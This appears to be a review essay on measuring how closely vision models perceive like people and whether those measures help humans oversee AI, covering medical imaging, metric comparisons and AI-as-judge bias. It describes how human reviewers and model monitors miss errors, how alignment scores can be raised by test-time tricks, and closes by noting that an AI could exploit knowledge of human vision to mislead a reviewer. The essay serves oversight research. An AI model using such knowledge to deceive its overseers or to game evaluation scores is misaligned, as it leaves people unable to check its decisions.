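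A harder test would show whether the AligNet student learned to use the information people use, or only which kinds of object people group together in ordinary photographs. An experimenter could generate foxes, cats and starfish with one another's colours, textures and backgrounds, then select sets on which the student, its control and the original network make different choices. New participants would pick the odd one out without being told what to ignore. If the student uses the same information as people, it should agree with them almost as often as they agree with one another. If it learned only the groupings, its agreement should fall sharply. Reznik and colleagues ran a comparable test on robust classifiers, and none stood out as closer to people. In that test, the majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time.

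The experimenter should also attack the student by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes its odd-one-out choice, then show the altered images to people. If a perturbation of 2 levels changes the student's choice from the starfish to the cat, while people still pick the starfish, the student has learned people's judgments but is still sensitive to changes that don't affect people's choices. Running the same attack on the original network and the control would show whether training on human judgments reduced that sensitivity.

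## Whether these measurements can help people oversee AI systems

Psychophysical comparisons can show where people can't reliably check a model's decision by looking at the input. They don't yet provide a score that an overseer could use to decide how far to trust a model. Human-like perception only weakly predicts performance on new images, and which models count as most human-like often depends on the measure used. Even a model that perceived inputs exactly as people do might not do what people want.

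### What a person's approval can establish

A reviewer checks a model's decision by looking at the input and judging whether the answer fits it. But the model may have used information in the input that the reviewer cannot see. The argument for using these measurements in oversight is that the reviewer's approval would then not establish that the decision was sound.

The argument matters most where the main safeguard is a person looking at the image, as when a radiologist rereads a scan or a moderator opens a flagged photograph. It fits less well when reviewers also have test results or a patient's history, and many automated decisions get no review at all.

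There is strong evidence that models can use information people can't see. Small changes to an image can determine a network's answer while barely affecting people's answers. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) found that vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are still vulnerable to such changes.

Even images that no attacker has perturbed can contain information that people can't see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from scans. On X-rays, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it, which equals the proportion correct in a paired forced choice. The formula for that task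 gives a d′ between about 1.9 and 3.3. Radiologists perform at chance, according to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, so their d′ is about 0.

The workshop summary adds that the explanation is unknown, though Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several obvious ones. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. Networks trained on X-rays filtered to keep only fine detail still did well, even when no anatomy was visible.

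These experiments show that models can detect race from medical scans, but not that diagnostic models use this information. A network trained to find pneumonia might ignore race. But Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than others, and suggest that hidden information about race could be one cause. A radiologist who reviewed every scan would not be able to tell whether race had influenced the result.

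A reviewer's approval is better evidence that a model's answer is correct when the reviewer could have answered without the model. If a model labels a photograph "elephant" and a person sees an elephant, the label is right, whatever the model based it on. The person would also reject most adversarial errors, because an elephant photograph altered to make the model answer "clock" still looks like an elephant. Approval is much weaker evidence when the reviewer can't check the answer by looking, as with a tumour too small to see.

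It also establishes less when a reviewer checks a sample of decisions and then trusts the model with the rest. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, a reviewer who checked 300 randomly chosen decisions would find no mistakes only about 5 per cent of the time, so after a clean sample the rate is probably lower. But this applies only to inputs like those in the sample. A model that relies on traces left by one make of scanner may start making errors when the hospital buys another, and the reviewer could not have learned this from the sample.

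### Using instruments instead of eyes

Overseers could use tools to detect what a model responds to when they can't see it themselves, much as doctors use X-rays to see inside the body.

Gichoya and colleagues tried one such tool, the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. When they covered the marked regions, the AUC for predicting race fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, so the maps had missed part of the signal. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray gave nearly the same performance as the whole image, and a tool that marks locations is of little use when the information is almost everywhere. Maps that show people familiar patterns may also leave out what the model used, as Ilyas and colleagues argued about explanations in general.

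Some methods avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to see the pattern. Gichoya and colleagues exposed the hidden information about race by training networks to detect it. A hospital can compare a diagnostic model's error rates between groups of patients without knowing what the model responds to. Both methods require someone to suspect in advance that race plays a role and to have records of patients' race.

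Psychophysical tests can give people reason to be suspicious without such a guess. If a filter removes everything people can recognise in a scan and the model's accuracy hardly changes, the model can use something people don't, even if nobody can name it. The reply about instruments is therefore partly right, and measuring the gap in perception is one way to find out when people need instruments.

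Another model can also do the checking, but it may miss the same errors as the model it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this with language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They extended error consistency to account for whether two models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to each option. Nine models then graded 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct solutions.

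Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the graded model's accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, one Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent, against 41 for the Qwen model). The team also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

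The same problem would arise if a model's errors closely matched those of its human reviewers. Suppose a model and a reviewer each answer 90 per cent of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1 per cent of the questions, and the reviewer approves those mistakes. If their error consistency (κ) is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, both are wrong on 10 per cent, and the reviewer catches none of the model's errors. Reviewers benefit when a model relies on evidence they can see, but not if it misreads that evidence the same way they do.

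### When a model should detect more than people do

Sometimes people want a model to respond to things they can't see. Mayo Clinic researchers built a model, REDMOD, to detect early signs of pancreatic cancer in CT scans. They tested it on nearly 2,000 scans that doctors had originally read as normal, some from patients who later developed the disease. REDMOD flagged 73 per cent of the scans from those patients, while radiologists flagged 39 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm beats radiologists at spotting early pancreatic cancer*. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures were 68 and 23 per cent.

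Those are hit rates, which a model could raise simply by flagging more scans. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, describes another system, PANDA, that found more cancers than the average radiologist and raised fewer false alarms. In past scans from 20,530 consecutive patients, it cleared 99.9 per cent of those without cancer.

A score that rewarded agreement with radiologists would penalize a model for these extra detections, so overseers need to compare the model's answers with what later happened to the patients. Hospitals can do this with old scans, but a new patient's outcome may take years to emerge. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* notes that REDMOD still needs testing on patients whom doctors follow forward in time. The October review found no evidence yet that using AI on pancreatic scans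 improves survival.

Measuring how models and people differ is useful even when the goal is for a model to detect things people can't. A hospital could use the measurements to work out which of the model's alarms a radiologist can confirm by eye and which need a further test. The aim would be to learn how large the gap is and where it lies, rather than to close it.

### What a useful measure must do

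A measure of human-like perception would need to meet four conditions before overseers could rely on it:

- It must predict which models will fail on new inputs, and preferably which inputs they will fail on.
- It must agree with other measures of the same aspect of perception, or the result will depend on which test a developer chooses to report.
- It must hold across model families, because overseers will apply it to systems unlike those used to develop it.
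- It must survive being trained on. Once developers optimise a score, a high value must still mean what it meant before.

### Does human-like perception predict failures?

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether models need fewer examples to learn new categories when they judge similarity as people do. It was the broadest test, comparing 491 image classifiers with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people.

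They first worked out what to expect. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat or a dog?" The student interprets the answers using its own sense of similarity, which disagrees with the teacher's on a proportion ε of such questions. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is then

information = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With no disagreement, each answer carries one bit. At 10 per cent disagreement it carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and at 25 per cent it needs more than five times as many. At 50 per cent the answers carry no information. Above 50 per cent they become useful again, because a student that disagrees 90 per cent of the time can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which models with medium alignment learn worst.

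The data did show a U shape. The most aligned models learned new categories best, but the least aligned did better than those in the middle. The table shows a similar pattern in accuracy on three collections of unusual images, with alignment measured by the correlation between models' and people's similarity judgments.

| Image collection | Five most aligned models | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
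|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that networks tend to get wrong) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences are large, but each group contains only five of the 491 models, and the most aligned five may simply be better classifiers. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths used all the models and controlled for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlation between accuracy on these collections and distance from average alignment was only 0.11 to 0.24, which accounts for at most 6 per cent of the variation. Alignment better predicted how well models learned from one example per class, accounting for about 20 per cent of the variation. This relationship was weaker when the new categories were items of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten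 digits, which look least like the images used to measure alignment.

The match with the theory is also looser than it appears, because the formula puts the low point at 50 per cent disagreement, while the analysis put it at the average model's alignment. These are the same point only if the average model agreed with people about half the time.

None of these tests used computed perturbations, and Hoak and colleagues found that similarity to human behaviour is a very weak predictor of robustness to them. The study also predicted average accuracy rather than individual mistakes, so an overseer who knows that a model is unusually human-like could expect it to do somewhat better on unfamiliar images but would not know which of its answers to check.

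Newer work on multimodal models, which handle both images and text, mostly measures how similarly images and text are represented, rather than how closely models match human perception. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that vision-language models failed less often when their image and text components represented things more similarly. They argue that larger models will not remove the mismatch, because it comes from the data. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares vision models with language models and concludes that their similarity is not a universal proxy for a language model's ability. That similarity may mainly reflect abilities that depend on knowledge of the world.

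Direct comparisons still show a wide gap between models and people. In *CogGym* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in people's average judgments on tasks with images and GPT-5.2 for 47 per cent, compared with a human reference of 95 per cent. None of these three studies tests whether a multimodal model with more human-like perception fails less often on new inputs.

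### Do different measures agree?

*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of similarity to human or animal vision. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. The two models with the best overall results on Brain-Score, which combines brain recordings and behaviour, ranked 71st and 75th on the brain recordings alone. Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices correlated more with scores for an early visual area than with other behavioural measures.

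Some of this disagreement may be noise. If only half the variation in each of two scores is reliable, they will correlate at no more than 0.5 even if they measure exactly the same thing. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) found at least moderate correlations among all the measures it tested, so how closely the measures agree depends on which measures and models researchers compare.

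A cleaner test varies one aspect of training and keeps everything else the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with Joint Energy Models, the kind of hybrid that came closest to people overall in Golan and colleagues' experiment with photographs. The team trained 11 versions, changing the weight on estimating how natural an image is, rather than labelling it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It scored the same ImageNet networks on four comparisons with people:

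| Comparison with people | Weight that matched people best |
|---|---|
| Which parts of an image help identify the object | 0.3 |
| Which changes to a small image patch are noticeable, and which of two distorted patches is closer to the original | 0.6 |
| Which altered photographs cause errors | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Whether shape or texture decides the label | about 0.5 to 0.6 |

Similar networks did best on three of the four measures, while a network trained more heavily on labels did best on the fourth. In two further comparisons, which used separate networks, the best weight was 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks and 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous images. Because those networks were trained on different images, the range from 0.3 to 0.8 may overstate how much the measures disagree.

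These results give the weight at which each measure peaks, not how the measures correlate. Two measures could rise and fall together over most of the range and still peak at different weights. The peak for shape also depends on how the team defined a match. Shape bias alone kept rising with the weight, and the middle of the range came out best only because the team also considered accuracy.

An October study, *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026), reports correlations, though between two different properties of a model. It tested 25 image and video generators on pairs of pictures, one original and one altered to look unnatural. Some alterations gave rendered scenes the wrong shadows, reflections or direction of light. Others turned the eyes and mouth of a face upside down, which looks grotesque in an upright face but is hard to notice when the whole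 face is upside down (the Thatcher illusion).

These generators learn to recover images from noise, and Fukiage measured how much each alteration increased their prediction errors. The average increase, scaled to make models comparable, shows how strongly a model reacts to unnatural changes. Fukiage calls this sensitivity, but it is not d′. Human alignment is the correlation, across pairs, between the increase in a model's error and the drop in people's ratings of naturalness. A model that reacted strongly and equally to every alteration would have high sensitivity but no human alignment.

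The next table shows how closely the two properties went together across the 25 models.

| Pictures | Correlation of sensitivity with human alignment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All faces | 0.663 | 0.086 to 0.905 |
| Upright faces | 0.667 | −0.215 to 0.904 |
| Upside-down faces | 0.723 | 0.118 to 0.923 |
| All rendered scenes | 0.821 | 0.542 to 0.922 |
| Cast shadows | 0.810 | 0.424 to 0.960 |
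| Direction of light | 0.051 | −0.417 to 0.570 |
| Reflections | −0.371 | −0.704 to 0.364 |

More sensitive models judged shadows more as people do, but there was no clear sign of this for reflections or the direction of light. Larger models reacted more strongly to wrong reflections without coming closer to people's ratings, though the intervals are too wide to establish that the relationship for reflections is negative. A developer who saw only the overall figure of 0.821 for scenes might conclude that a more sensitive model judges all aspects of lighting more as people do.

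Alignment on one task also could not substitute for alignment on another. Across 11 image generators, alignment on the rendered scenes had a rank correlation of 0.827 with how much people liked their pictures. The correlation was only 0.191 for alignment on faces, though many models were already close to the human ceiling on that task.

### Different model families and training to the test

A correlation across hundreds of models can come mostly from differences between model families. In Sucholutsky and Griffiths' data, nearly all MobileNet models had low to medium alignment with people and learned poorly from few examples, while BEiT models had very low alignment and learned well. Within a family, one property often changed without the other. Deeper ResNets were more aligned but no better at learning from few examples, and deeper models in the related ResNet-RS family were better learners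 but no more aligned.

In Athreya and Malladi's tests of perceptual grouping, the newest commercial models from a single company differed by at least 32 percentage points in how often they matched people's choices about colour. This gap was as wide as the range across 15 image networks with very different training. An overseer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to the next release from the same company.

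The last condition, surviving optimisation, is the hardest to test, but some scores are clearly easy to raise. Shape bias counts only the images that a model labels by shape or texture. Suppose a model labels 48 of 1,200 images by shape and 2 by texture, and gives nonsense answers to the other 1,150. Its shape bias is 96 per cent, the same as people's.

Error consistency can rise without any training. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) blurred the test images before giving them to a version of CLIP. Its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap to the agreement between people. The previous record of 0.31 belonged to Imagen, an image generator that shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which also removes fine detail. Researchers had speculated that learning to generate images made Imagen more human-like,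 but shrinking CLIP's input in the same way raised its κ to 0.35.

People lose fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds, and the blur that worked best roughly matched that loss. A system that always blurred its input would therefore ignore some of what people miss. But CLIP's weights didn't change, so the higher score doesn't show that the network learned to see more like a person. If a developer applied the blur only during the test, the score wouldn't measure the system people use.

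Wolff and colleagues also optimised a filter directly for error consistency, pushing CLIP towards a wrong answer wherever the target pattern of human responses contained an error. The filter had 12,544 parameters and fewer than 12,000 training images, so the team forced it to be smooth, expecting it to otherwise overfit and become a noisy, adversarial-looking pattern. A network with millions of trainable weights has far more capacity to overfit. Maximum κ also requires roughly human accuracy, so training a better-than-human model on this score would teach it to make mistakes.

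Similarity judgments look more promising, since AligNet's gains extended to tasks outside its training. Overseers could protect any measure by keeping some tests out of training. For example, they could use metamers and perturbations to check a network trained on similarity judgments.

### Perceptual alignment and alignment of aims

All these measures concern what a model responds to and which things it treats as alike. Whether a system pursues the goals people want is a separate question, although both are called "alignment".

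Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that representing the world in the same way is a precursor to expressing common values. They imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. The two know the same materials well, but would struggle to explain their values to each other or to draw the same lesson from an experiment they watched together.

Suppose the owners of a household robot show it a few objects it must handle gently. If the robot groups objects by fragility, as its owners do, it can extend the rule from a wine glass to a porcelain bowl. If it groups them by colour, it may be gentle with a transparent plastic cup and rough with the bowl. Correcting it would take many more examples, and its owners might not notice the misunderstanding until something broke.

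Shared perception therefore helps people convey what they want, but it doesn't ensure that a system will do it. Two robots could have identical visual networks, with one trained to protect fragile objects and the other to smash them. Both would need to recognise a wine glass, and any score based on the visual network alone would be the same for both. Asking the robots to name or compare objects wouldn't distinguish them either, because both could answer correctly.

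Divergence from human perception can also be useful. REDMOD, for example, may serve patients better because it responds to signs that radiologists miss. Sucholutsky and Griffiths accept that human representations are the wrong target in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where a model should match the laws that govern the system. They also warn that models trained to match people may pick up or amplify social biases. Chang Ortega and colleagues say that human-likeness does not guarantee fairness, safety or robustness, because a human-like model can reproduce people's errors and overconfidence.

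A model that captures human perception well could help someone mislead people. Gaziv and colleagues, for example, used robust networks to change what people saw. An AI system could use the same knowledge of human vision to show a reviewer the relevant evidence or to find what the reviewer will misread.
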